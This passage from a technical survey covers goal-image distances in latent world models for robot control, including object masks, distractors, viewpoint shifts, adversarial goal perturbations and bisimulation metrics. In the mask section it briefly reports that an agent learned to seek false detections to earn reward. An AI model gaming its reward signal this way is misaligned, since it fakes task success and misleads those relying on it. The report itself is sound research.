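| Distance between slot masks | 58% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Slots clearly helped with stacking and the square nut, but mostly by giving the policy a better input. Planning with the slot distance added only three successes in 50 attempts at stacking and two with the nut. When the planning cost compared the image regions assigned to each slot instead of the slots themselves, stacking succeeded less often than with no planning. Spieler and colleagues attribute this to the background and large objects dominating the cost, so small objects were again neglected.

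DINO-WM failed at all four tasks, but it had no policy to start from. Without its policy, Slot-MPC also failed at the stacking and nut tasks, and it succeeded in 32% of attempts with the button and 18% with the lever.

Encoders with object latents can also miss small objects. The encoders in all three systems learn by reconstructing images, so leaving out a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction error.

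### Marking the target with a mask

A user can also name the object and let a detector find it. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the goal as a black-and-white mask that marks the target in the current camera image. The system updates the mask at every step and gives it to the policy along with the image, so it uses no goal photograph or latent distance.

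The mask can also supply the reward. With the camera on the arm, the target takes up more of the image as the hand approaches. If the mask covers a fraction $m$ of the image, the reward is

$$R=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10m}}-1 .$$

The formula gives 0.05 when the mask covers 1% of the image and 0.46 when it covers 10%. It amplifies small masks, which helps when the target is still far away. A step penalty encourages the robot to reach the target quickly.

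In simulation, policies with a mask as their goal input reached 99.9% of targets, including objects absent from training. Those policies were trained with a reward based on true distance, but the mask reward performed similarly in a separate comparison. For picking up objects, Shahriar and colleagues gave the mask reward only when the mask lay between the gripper's fingers. Nine of 11 training runs exceeded 90% success, compared with two of 11 for agents that had the target's exact position and a distance reward. The distance reward gave no incentive to align the fingers, and in the failed runs the hand hovered near the object.

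The result depends on the detector. On a real arm, an agent using the detector Detic learned to reach four objects within 60,000 steps. With Grounding DINO, the agent failed to reach the objects and learned to exploit occasional vision errors, as in SMORL's tracking problem, by seeking out false detections that earned a reward.

This kind of mask identifies the object to approach, but not where to put it. The pick-up task needed extra rewards for touching and lifting the object, and the lifting reward used the object's height. A user who wants a cup moved to a particular shelf would still need another way to specify the shelf.

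### Training on what decides success

Researchers can also keep the whole-image latent and add a training loss for the quantities that define success, as Hara and Suzuki did with LeWorldModel.

Their gain on stacking was only about 5 percentage points, perhaps because the planning cost remained the plain latent distance. The extra loss can make the encoder store an object more precisely without increasing the object's weight in that distance. Suppose one latent coordinate equals the object's position multiplied by 0.1. A linear formula can multiply it by 10 and recover the position exactly, so a loss for predicting the position is already zero, but the coordinate contributes only a hundredth as much to the squared distance as it would at full scale.

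Changing the cost can have a much larger effect, as it did with the position-only cost in the two-room arena. Li and colleagues needed true positions to find the relevant directions, but they also trained a network, without position labels, to predict how many steps separate two recorded frames. Using its output as the planning cost raised success from 7.0% to 96.7% on their main set of two-room tests.

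Step counts don't reliably fix the neglect of objects. In Meta-World, Sakib and colleagues tried a learned step-count cost called TEMPO, which also failed at all six object tasks. It mostly reflected how long the arm would take to move. LEXA's step counts did help with objects, so the outcome seems to depend on how the network learns the step counts and what data it learns them from.

A cost function built around the stages of the task worked better in Meta-World. It measures the distance from the hand to the object before contact, and from the object to its target after contact. Sakib and colleagues trained it on states that the planner had visited. With the simulator still supplying exact predictions, average success rose to 56% after one round of training and 68% after two. With the learned predictor, success fell back to nearly zero because the predicted latents didn't capture the fine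 details of contact. An encoder can therefore represent an object well in real images even when the predicted latents do not.

### What each remedy assumes about the object

All of these methods bring in some knowledge that the goal image doesn't contain.

| Remedy | What people provide or assume | What counts towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| *ROLL* | A fixed background and a recording of the robot alone | Every visible object except the robot |
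| SMORL | Objects that look different and can be moved one at a time | Each detected object in turn |
| Particle distance | Labels for the particles in 20 images | Every particle classified as an object |
| Slot-MPC | A fixed number of slots, and demonstrations for the policy | Every slot, including the arm and background |
| Object masks | The target's name and a detector that recognises it | The named object |
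| Extra losses and staged costs | True positions or progress labels during training | The quantities that someone has chosen |

Removing the robot is easier than choosing among the remaining objects, because the robot is the same in every task. If a photograph shows a cup in its new place and a spoon that someone accidentally nudged, *ROLL*'s reward includes the spoon's position as well as the cup's. SMORL would try to move each of them in turn. Naming the cup would resolve the ambiguity, but the photograph alone would no longer specify the goal.

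## Changing backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints

An encoder's latents also change with things that have nothing to do with the task. After a user takes a goal photograph, for example, the sun may move, someone may leave a mug on the table, or the camera may get knocked.

### How irrelevant changes enter the distance

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, describe such scenes with a model that splits the true situation into a task state $s$ and a distractor $\xi$. The robot's actions affect only the task state, and the distractor changes on its own:

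$$p(s',\xi'\mid s,\xi,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi).$$

An ideal encoder would give two images the same latent exactly when they show the same task state. In practice, encoders also store part of the distractor. In the simplest case, the two kinds of information lie at right angles in latent space, and the squared distance to the goal is a sum:

$$\lVert z-z_g\rVert^2=\lVert\Delta_{\text{task}}\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta_{\text{distractor}}\rVert^2 .$$

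Suppose plan A leaves a block at a squared task distance of 1 from its target but knocks a mug away from its place in the goal photograph, which adds 9 to the total. Plan B leaves the block at a squared task distance of 4 and doesn't touch the mug. The totals are 10 and 4, so the planner picks B, although A does better at the task.

The mug can reverse the ranking because the plans affect it differently. A flickering lamp fits Luo and colleagues' model better because no action changes it. An accurate world model would predict the same flicker for every plan and add the same amount to every cost, so the ranking would stay the same.

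The lamp is a bigger problem when the distance is used as the reward, because the agent then compares different moments. If the lamp adds 9 at one step and 0 at the next, an action that moves the block away from the goal, from a squared distance of 1 to 4, appears to raise the reward from −10 to −4. This noise averages out over many attempts because no policy can influence the lamp, but the agent needs more data to learn.

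### When a mismatched goal photograph is harmless

Now suppose the mismatch never changes, because the user took the photograph in daylight and the robot works under a lamp. Let $\delta$ be the latent difference between a plan's outcome and the goal if the lighting matched, and let $c$ be the constant shift due to the lamp. The planning cost is

$$\lVert\delta+c\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+2\,\delta^{\top}c+\lVert c\rVert^2 .$$

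The last term is the same for every plan. If $c$ is at right angles to all the differences between plans and the goal, the middle term is zero and the ranking doesn't change. Otherwise, the middle term lowers the cost of plans whose errors partly cancel the lamp's effect.

In the following example, the first latent coordinate is the block's position and the second is mostly brightness.

| Lighting shift $c$ | Cost of plan A, $\delta=(1,0)$ | Cost of plan B, $\delta=(-2,0)$ | Planner's choice |
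|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 1 | 4 | A |
| $(0,3)$ | 10 | 13 | A |
| $(1,3)$ | 13 | 10 | B |

With the shift in the last row, the plan with the lowest possible cost leaves the block one unit from its target, so a better search would only bring the block closer to that wrong position.

Even a shift at right angles can change the ranking if the planner adds up unsquared distances along the rollout, as PLDM does. A rollout at distances 4 and 0 from the goal has a sum of 4, so it ranks ahead of a rollout that stays at 2.5 for both steps, which has a sum of 5. With the shift $(0,3)$, each distance $d$ becomes $\sqrt{d^2+9}$. The sums become 8 and about 7.8, and the ranking reverses.

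A fixed success threshold is even more fragile than a ranking of plans, because it requires knowing what distance a perfect outcome would have as well as how the plans are ordered. Suppose the robot stops once the squared distance falls below 2. Under the lamp, the shift $(0,3)$ gives even a perfectly placed block a squared distance of 9, so the robot never stops. Raising the threshold to 11 fixes this, but in daylight the robot would then accept a block with a squared task distance of almost 11.

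Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, found a constant mismatch by accident while testing LeWorldModel on the two-joint arm task. Their software drew the chequered floor in a slightly different position from the training images. With the arm in the same pose, the squared latent distance between the new image and the original was 223. Moving the arm by 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees, gave a squared distance of only 193.

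Using such redrawn images as goals lowered success from 56% to between 27% and 30%. The predictor never processes the goal image, so its errors on unfamiliar floors can't explain the drop. LeWorldModel ranks plans by the squared distance between the predicted last state and the goal in latent space. A shift in the goal's latent at right angles to the differences between the plans' last states would not have changed the ranking. The changed floor therefore shifted the goal's latent partly along those differences, most likely in directions that also encode the arm's pose.

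### Removing what the images have in common

*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, the 2019 successor to RIG, gives its autoencoder the first image of the attempt as context. The decoder can take the table, the lighting and the object's colour from that image, so the rest of the latent only needs to encode what can change during the attempt. The current state and the practice goal share the same context, so unchanging features don't affect the distance between them. This helps when the object's colour differs between attempts. It doesn't help if someone switches on a lamp halfway through an attempt, because the first image doesn't show the new light.

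*Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) applies a related idea to planning. Its world model receives the current image and the goal image, and learns to predict the difference between future images and the goal rather than the future images themselves. The difference is zero wherever the images match, so the model doesn't have to store anything about an unchanged background. But if the mug has moved since the goal photograph was taken, the model still has to represent it, because it appears in the difference.

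Both methods remove what the images share. A goal photograph taken in different light is a harder case because its lighting differs from that of the other images.

### Distractors in tasks with a true reward

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that adds distractions to simulated control tasks by changing the backgrounds, colours and camera positions. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022) improved on earlier methods in this benchmark by training the encoder with a bisimulation metric, a distance based on rewards and future behaviour. The method helped even when the agent already trained on randomly altered images.

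Luo and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 14 image-based tasks with six kinds of distraction. Greyscale videos in the background, a common test in earlier work, added little difficulty, but random pixel noise that changed at every step remained hard.

The agents in these studies received a true reward, which pushes the encoder to keep the robot's pose and ignore the video behind it. An encoder trained only to reconstruct or predict lacks this signal, so the video result doesn't show that its latent distances would be reliable for planning when the background changes.

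### Latent world models with new colours and backgrounds

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing platform that can change one feature of a scene at a time. Its Push-T tests used start and goal images from recordings of a random policy. Even without any visual change, the latent world model LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of these attempts, compared with 94% when the images came from expert recordings.

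| What changed colour | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Painted marker | 14% | 10% | 20% |

The painted marker is a green T that stays in the same place in every scene and doesn't show where the block should go. Recolouring it still cut LeWorldModel's success by almost three quarters. DINO-WM's frozen encoder may be less sensitive to colour, but its success rate was already so low that its small drops are weak evidence of this.

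Maes and colleagues also tried many background colours with LeWorldModel. The success rate stayed high for colours near the original white and for shades of green, but collapsed for stronger reds, blues and purples. They suggest that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the shapes in the scene, and that green backgrounds do little harm because the marker is green. When they added coloured squares as distractors, the performance of all the models held up with a few squares but dropped quickly with more.

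DINO-WM shows a clearer drop when its starting performance is better. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 50 start-goal pairs in a point maze. The table converts the paper's relative losses into success rates. The last column is for a version of DINO-WM trained with random backgrounds in 40% of its data.

| Test scene | DINO-WM | With random backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|
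| Original background | 80% | 82% |
| Slight colour change | 72% | 82% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% |
| Strong colour gradient | 48% | 64% |
| Moving dots | 78% | 82% |

Varied training backgrounds helped most when the test backgrounds resembled them. Under the strong gradient, which was outside the training range, the model lost more than a fifth of its original success rate. With an extra encoder trained with a bisimulation metric, the success rate started slightly lower, at 78%, but barely fell under any of these changes.

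Moving distractors hardly mattered in the maze, but on Push-T they cut DINO-WM's success from 48% to 12%. The Push-T model had trained on only 1,000 samples, so it isn't clear whether the task or the shortage of data made it more vulnerable to distractors.

Toso and colleagues also examined the latents directly, using DINOv2 to encode images of three maze states, each with three backgrounds. Images of the same state lay far apart along the direction in which the latents varied most, because that direction mainly reflected the background. This supports the additive account, since a distance over all the coordinates would include that difference in full.

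Training an encoder to predict future latents doesn't necessarily remove the background either. A background that stays the same throughout a recording is easy to predict, so the prediction loss doesn't penalise the encoder for storing it. Toso and colleagues call such information "slow features".

### Encoder, predictor or distance

A changed scene can also cause failures through the predictor, which may mispredict an action's effect when starting from an unfamiliar latent. *Flow-JEPA* (Huo, Song and Luo, 2026) provides evidence of this. It compares LeWorldModel with a model that predicts in a different way, after adding random noise to a patch of background away from the robot and the relevant objects.

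LeWorldModel uses each prediction as input for the next, so an early error can affect later predictions. It also trains only on latents of clean images. Flow-JEPA starts with random latents for the whole future trajectory and moves them step by step towards a realistic trajectory. Its training therefore includes many latents between random noise and the latents of real images.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, noisy | Flow-JEPA, clean | Flow-JEPA, noisy |
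|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 87% | 76% | 100% | 96% |
| Two-joint arm | 86% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| Push-T | 96% | 58% | 96% | 90% |
| Moving a cube | 74% | 58% | 82% | 66% |

The Push-T result is the most informative. In that task, Flow-JEPA used a frozen encoder from a model that, like LeWorldModel, predicts one step at a time, and the planner still scored only the last predicted latent. But success under noise was 32 points higher than LeWorldModel's, so much of LeWorldModel's loss on this task probably came from its predictor. In the cube task, Flow-JEPA lost as much as LeWorldModel, so a different predictor isn't always enough. Huo and colleagues also note that they changed both the training method and the way the model predicts a trajectory, without testing each change separately.

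An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, measured the combined effect of the encoder and the predictor by adding noise to the camera images while keeping the goal image clean. LeWorldModel's success rate fell by 26 percentage points in the two-room task, 75 on Push-T, 41 with the two-joint arm and 22 with the cube.

They also derived a condition under which a visual change can't alter the planner's choice. Let $x_j$ be the predicted final latent of plan $j$ from the clean image, $\tilde x_j$ the prediction from the altered image, and $r_j=\lVert x_j-\tilde x_j\rVert$ the distance between them. The plan's cost can change by at most

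$$b_j=r_j\big(\lVert x_j-z_g\rVert+\lVert\tilde x_j-z_g\rVert\big).$$

If the best plan leads every other plan $j$ by more than $b_{\text{best}}+b_j$, it stays the best.

Suppose two plans end at distances 1 and 2 from the goal, so their costs, the squared distances, are 1 and 4. If noise moves each predicted latent by 0.2, the costs change by at most 0.44 and 0.84. These changes add up to less than the gap of 3, so the ranking cannot change. If the noise moves each latent by 0.6, the costs could become 2.56 and 1.96, and the planner would choose the worse plan. A visual change is therefore most likely to alter the planner's choice when the candidate plans have similar costs, as they often do late in a search.

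Training with noisy images made the latents much more stable. For Push-T, An and colleagues divided the distance that noise spread one scene's latents by the distance to the nearest other scene. Without noise in training, the typical ratio was 1.41, so noise could move a scene's latent further than the gap between neighbouring scenes. After eight predicted steps, the ratio was 1.86. Training with noise reduced these ratios to 0.10 and 0.19. Planning under noise also recovered across a range of training noise levels, although the best level differed between tasks.

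Stability alone is a poor aim, because an encoder that gives every image the same latent is perfectly stable. An and colleagues came close to this by removing the loss term that prevents collapse. The resulting two-room model was the least sensitive to noise of those they compared, but its success rate on clean images was only 33%, compared with at least 96% for the others. They therefore also checked whether the distance between latents of different states remained larger than the spread caused by noise.

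The choice of pretrained encoder matters too. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) trained the same kind of predictor on several frozen encoders and used the predictors to plan robot-arm tasks. With corrupted or partly covered images, planning succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and one with VideoMAEv2. However, planning with VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 had failed in most episodes even with clean images, so the result favours V-JEPA 2.1 for planning but doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from resistance to visual changes.

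### When the camera moves

A change of viewpoint is harder to treat as an added distractor, because it also moves the relevant objects in the image. Suppose a goal photograph shows a block at pixel column 50, and someone then turns the camera so that everything appears 10 pixels further right. A correctly placed block now appears at column 60. If the latent records image positions, the latent distance to the goal is smallest when the block appears at column 50, which is now the wrong place on the table.

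The shift $c$ in the earlier formula now points along the task direction. If the camera also moves closer or views the table from the side, the apparent sizes of objects and the apparent gaps between them change, so no single correction in pixels will fix every position.

A photograph that shows a human hand raises a similar problem, because the robot can't reproduce the hand. If the encoder gives a hand and a gripper similar latents, the planner can lower its cost by holding the gripper where the hand was, even when the task requires the gripper to let go and move away. If the encoder represents them differently, the hand adds a mismatch that no plan can remove.

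One remedy is to train on several cameras at once. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues, 2017) trains an encoder $f$ on synchronised videos of the same events. For an image $x$, let $x^+$ be the image from another camera at the same moment, and $x^-$ an image from the same camera at a different moment. Training aims for

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+m<\lVert f(x)-f(x^-)\rVert^2,$$

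where $m$ is a fixed margin. The images $x$ and $x^-$ share a background and a viewing angle, so the encoder can satisfy this condition only by responding to what has changed between the two moments. The researchers used distances between such latents as a reward for a robot that learned from videos of a human.

This training targets changes in viewpoint but not in lighting. If a lamp comes on during the recording, both cameras record the change at the same moment, so it helps the encoder match the two views and tell different moments apart. Training therefore favors latents that encode whether the lamp is on.

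The world-model tests with new colours, backgrounds and noise kept the camera fixed. A separate analysis in *V-JEPA 2* moved the camera and found a problem that arises even when the current and goal images come from the same camera. V-JEPA 2-AC receives actions in the robot's coordinates, but has to infer from a single camera view which way they will move the arm in the image.

The researchers recorded arm movements from different camera positions. For each pair of neighbouring frames, they searched for the action whose predicted outcome was closest to the second frame and compared it with the real action. The inferred directions were rotated relative to the real ones, and the rotation grew almost linearly with the camera's position. The error averaged about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm.

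A moderate rotation slows the robot's progress but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the hand is 20 cm from its target and makes a 5 cm movement that points 30 degrees off course, it ends 15.9 cm away instead of 15 cm. Replanning can then correct the course. V-JEPA 2-AC still moved the hand to within 4 cm of its goal every time, though by a less direct route. Tasks that need a precise movement at the right moment, such as grasping, leave less room for correction.

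The test doesn't separate the effects of the predictor and the distance, because the chosen action depends on both. But a consistent rotation suggests that the model predicted the direction of actions incorrectly, since a bad distance between images would be less likely to produce such a regular error.

### Goal images altered on purpose

Bhosikar and colleagues' main result, from November 2026, is that deliberate changes to a goal image can lower LeWorldModel's success even when a person would not notice them. On Push-T, changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels reduced success from 87% to 32%. Random noise of up to twice that size had no measurable effect. Deliberate changes also lowered success in the other three standard LeWorldModel tasks, though less in the cube task, where the cube often started close enough to its target to count as a success.

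The direction of the change explains the difference. Random noise barely moved the latent, but the chosen changes moved it towards the latent of a scene with the block somewhere else. The planner then worked as usual towards the wrong goal. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the block ended nearer to the false position than the true one in 65% of attempts.

Stronger noise may explain why An and colleagues found large losses when the random noise here was harmless. If their noise level of 0.08 refers to brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, their noise was about four times as strong. An encoder can therefore withstand weak random noise and still be vulnerable to a weaker change chosen to disrupt it.

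Making these changes requires access to the encoder's weights, which are public for LeWorldModel. Comparing each new latent with the model's prediction can reveal some altered camera images, but not an altered goal image, because the model never predicts the goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal image with the first camera image instead, but they didn't test this defence.

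## Bisimulation metrics as task-relevant distances

Most encoders learn from how scenes look, so a lamp or a stray mug can change the distance between two latents. Under a bisimulation metric, two states are close if they bring similar rewards now and lead to similar states later, regardless of how they look. Computing this metric directly for images is rarely practical, so researchers train an encoder so that distances between its latents match the metric.

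### The metric term by term

Bisimulation began in computer science as a test of whether two systems behave identically. In reinforcement learning, two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. This test is too strict for learned models, since the slightest difference in reward separates two states. Ferns and colleagues therefore turned it into a distance in 2004 and extended it to continuous states in 2011. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, give it as

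$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big|+c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);d\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward when the agent takes the same action in both states. The second term compares the resulting distributions over next states using $W_1$, the transport distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, $W_1$ is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where $d$ measures how far the earth travels. When both next states are certain, $W_1$ is the distance $d$ between them. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, weights the future much like a discount factor. The maximum selects the action on which the two states differ most, so one action with different consequences is enough to separate them.

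Because $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, the calculation starts with a distance of zero for every pair and repeatedly substitutes the current distances into the right-hand side to get new ones. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $c$, so the distances converge to a single solution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do the distances.

Checking every action is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. In 2020 Castro proposed an on-policy version, which considers only what one policy $\pi$ does. If the world and the policy are both deterministic, this version reduces to a comparison of future rewards:

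$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j)=(1-c)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}c^k\,\big|r_{i,k}-r_{j,k}\big|,$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the reward that the policy collects $k$ steps after starting from $s_i$.

### Why a changed background adds nothing

Suppose two images show the same arm and block, one in front of a white wall and the other in front of a film. The background doesn't affect the reward, so the first term is zero for every action. The probability that the arm and block end up in a given position is also the same in both cases, so the transport can match each possible next scene with the same scene in front of the other background. Every distance starts at zero, so this match adds nothing to the distance between the images in the first round, and the same holds in every later round. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that pixels can change without changing bisimilarity.

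Luo and colleagues prove this for their model of distractors, in which the background changes on its own. They also show that the on-policy version guarantees it only if the policy ignores the background. For example, a policy might take one route in daylight and another under a lamp. If the rewards come at different times along the two routes, the two lighting conditions are a positive distance apart, even if the routes are equally good overall.

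### Distance along a chain

Consider a row of states with a goal at one end. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the policy walks to the goal and stays there. From the goal, the future rewards are 1, 1, 1 and so on. From a state $n$ steps away, they are $n$ zeros followed by ones. The two sequences differ only in the first $n$ places, so

$$d_\pi(\text{goal},n)=(1-c)\,(1+c+\dots+c^{\,n-1})=1-c^n .$$

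| Steps to the goal | Distance, $c=0.9$ | Added by the last step | Distance, $c=0.99$ | Added by the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.0006 | 0.39 | 0.006 |

The distance always orders the states correctly, unlike the latent distances that reversed direction far from the goal. But with $c=0.9$ it is almost flat at 50 steps, where an error of 0.001 in a predicted latent would exceed the change from one step of progress. A larger $c$ spreads distant states out more but shrinks the differences near the goal.

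On this chain, $1-c^n$ also equals $1-c$ times the difference in value between the goal and the state, so the metric contains no information about progress that a value function lacks.

The on-policy distance can fail in two ways. If the policy never reaches the reward, all unrewarded states have the same future rewards, all zero, so the distance between any two of them is zero. And if the goal is in the middle of a corridor, a state five steps to its left and one five steps to its right have identical future rewards, so their distance is zero even though the agent has to walk in opposite directions. The version that considers every action avoids both problems, because walking right takes the agent closer to the goal from one state and further away from the other.

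### Training an encoder to match the metric

Zhang and colleagues call their method Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. The agent acts in the environment, stores every step with its reward, and repeats the following updates:

1. It draws a batch of recorded steps and pairs each one with another step at random.
2. It trains the policy and value function with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The value function's error also changes the encoder.
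3. It trains the encoder so that the L1 distance between each pair of latents approaches a target based on the metric.
4. It trains a model to predict the next latent as a Gaussian.

The encoder loss in step 3 is

$$\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat P$ is the learned model and the bars mark latents that the update treats as constant. $W_2$ is a transport distance based on squared lengths. It replaces $W_1$ because it has a simple formula for Gaussians, which combines the gap between their means with the difference in their spreads.

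Suppose two latents of the same scene are 1 apart because of the wall, the rewards are equal, and the predicted next latents are also 1 apart. With $\gamma=0.9$, the target distance is 0.9. Once the encoder matches that distance and the predicted next latents are also about 0.9 apart, the target drops to about 0.81. As this repeats, the wall's influence gradually fades. If the rewards differ, the loss keeps the latents apart. The method works less well when the two recorded actions differ, because the same scene then leads to different predicted outcomes.

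Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with videos playing behind them and on a highway driving task with changing weather and clouds. They report that it was far more robust than encoders trained by reconstruction or contrastive learning. As in the other distractor studies, the agent received a true reward and no goal image.

### Collapse, explosion and dependence on the policy

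*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes the main faults of this approach. It proves that, with deterministic transitions, the average on-policy distance between two visited states is proportional to the average difference in their rewards. With the weights $1-c$ and $c$, the two averages are equal. If 1% of visited states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, two random states differ in reward about 2% of the time. The average distance is then about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most latents nearly coincide. Before the agent finds its first reward, all latents should coincide.

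Latents can also keep drifting further apart. Suppose the learned model always predicts next latents that are 10% further apart than the current ones. With $\gamma=0.99$ and equal rewards, each target is then $1.1\times0.99=1.089$ times the current distance. After 50 rounds of matching these targets, the distance would be about 70 times larger.

The metric also changes whenever the policy does. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure converges if the policy keeps improving. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong object that the policy depends on the encoder, so a collapsed encoder can prevent that improvement.

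They propose three remedies. To stop the explosion, they limit the norm of every latent and every prediction. With DBC's weights, the true metric can't exceed the range of the rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, so they keep all latents inside a ball of that diameter. To prevent collapse, they add a reward for situations the model predicts badly, which encourages exploration and makes rewards differ between states. They also train the encoder so that the action taken between two consecutive images can be predicted from their latents. The agent's actions don't affect the video behind the robot, so this loss preserves information about control without requiring the encoder to represent the background.

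DBC performed poorly in a pole-balancing task where the agent earned rewards only within 1% of the usual range of angles, and limiting the latents' length fixed most of the problem. In a task where a car must rock its way up a hill, every method without the exploration reward failed, and DBC with that reward was unstable until the researchers also limited the latents' length. On two image-based tasks, the repaired method beat DBC both with and without video backgrounds. Without video, however, it was no better than the same reinforcement learning algorithm with no metric.

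### Later revisions

Averaging rewards can hide differences between states. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example with two states in which the policy picks between two actions at random. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other 0, but the rewarded action differs between the states. Both average rewards are 0.5 and the on-policy distance is zero, so the metric would merge states that need different actions. Their revised metric compares rewards for every pair of actions before averaging, which gives a reward gap of 0.5. It also lets the relative weight of present reward and future states change during training.

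The drawback of this change is that two copies of the same state now also have a reward gap of 0.5, because the policy may pick different actions in them. Images that differ only in background are therefore no longer at distance zero unless the policy is deterministic. Luo and colleagues point out the same property in MICo, one of the two older methods that the revision builds on.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, cluster images instead of matching the distance between every pair. Their method learns a set of typical latents, called prototypes, and estimates a reward and a next latent for each. The encoder then learns to assign images to the prototypes that are closest by the bisimulation metric. They compared the clusters with the robot's true physical states while several distractions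 were present. The match improved throughout training, but it stayed poor for a similar method that clustered images by their dynamics without using rewards. They suspect that the dynamics included the distractions.

The formula for latent distance also affects how well the latents can match the metric. Suppose three states each bring a single reward at a different time, and all three are equally far from a state that brings none. Under the on-policy metric, any two of the three are then twice as far apart as each is from the unrewarded state. L1 distance can reproduce this exactly with one coordinate per reward, but Euclidean distance can't, because the unrewarded latent would have to lie halfway between every pair at once. *PAMD* (2026) observes that existing methods choose a formula in advance and assume the metric fits it, and proposes learning the formula as well.

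### Finding a reward when the user supplies an image

All of these methods require a reward, which the goal image was supposed to replace. If the user can write a reward for moving a block, the agent doesn't need a photograph of the result. Using latent distance to the photograph as the reward wouldn't help, since the metric would repeat that distance's mistakes about the lamp and the mug. An encoder trained with the reward for one task may also work poorly for others. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) finds that bisimulation encoders mainly keep the information the reward depends on, so they suit a known task better than an unknown later one.

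Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that is 1 when the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. This requires no task-specific formula. Their metric compares pairs, each made of a current state and a goal, so it measures how similar two tasks are. An encoder $\phi(s,g)$ for pairs learns from the loss

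$$\Big(\lVert\phi(s_i,g_i)-\phi(s_j,g_j)\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\lVert\bar\phi(s_i',g_i)-\bar\phi(s_j',g_j)\rVert_2\Big)^2 .$$

A second encoder, $\psi$, takes a single image and learns to satisfy

$$\psi(g)-\psi(s)\approx\phi(s,g)-\phi(g,g),$$

where $\phi(g,g)$ represents a task that is already complete.

This lets a user specify a goal by analogy. $\phi$ encodes the change between two photographs of someone closing a red drawer. Adding that encoding to the latent of a scene with a blue drawer gives roughly the latent of the scene with the blue drawer closed, even though nobody has photographed that scene.

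The tests used a simulated robot arm with drawers, a button and up to four irrelevant objects. Every method trained a policy with the same algorithm on the same 50,000 recorded steps. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

| Task | Goal-conditioned bisimulation | Variational autoencoder | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| Drawer, with video behind | 45% | 26% | 26% |
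| Drawer and button | 44% | 52% | 12% |
| Drawer and button, with video | 32% | 12% | 14% |
| Goal given by analogy | 40% | 28% | 13% |
| Goal given by analogy, with video | 30% | 11% | 12% |

Bisimulation had no clear advantage in clean scenes with an ordinary goal image, but its lead was much larger with videos in the background and with goals given by analogy.

Collapse was less of a risk here because the recordings came from a noisy expert that reached its goal in about 80% of attempts. A robot that starts without demonstrations would rarely receive the reward.

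The chain example suggests that $\phi(s,g)$ and $\phi(g,g)$ should be further apart when the policy needs more steps to reach the goal, so the L1 distance between $\psi(s)$ and $\psi(g)$ should behave like a discounted step count. This would be an advantage for measuring progress, although the paper doesn't use distance to a goal image as a reward or planning cost. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues list the dependence on step count as a limitation, because two similar tasks can look different if one takes longer.

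They also prove that, if every state can serve as a goal, their latents hold enough information to learn any task whose reward depends only on the state. When states are images, an encoder with this guarantee can't ignore the background, because a reward could depend on whether the wall is red. Someone still has to decide which differences matter when the agent checks whether it has reached the goal.

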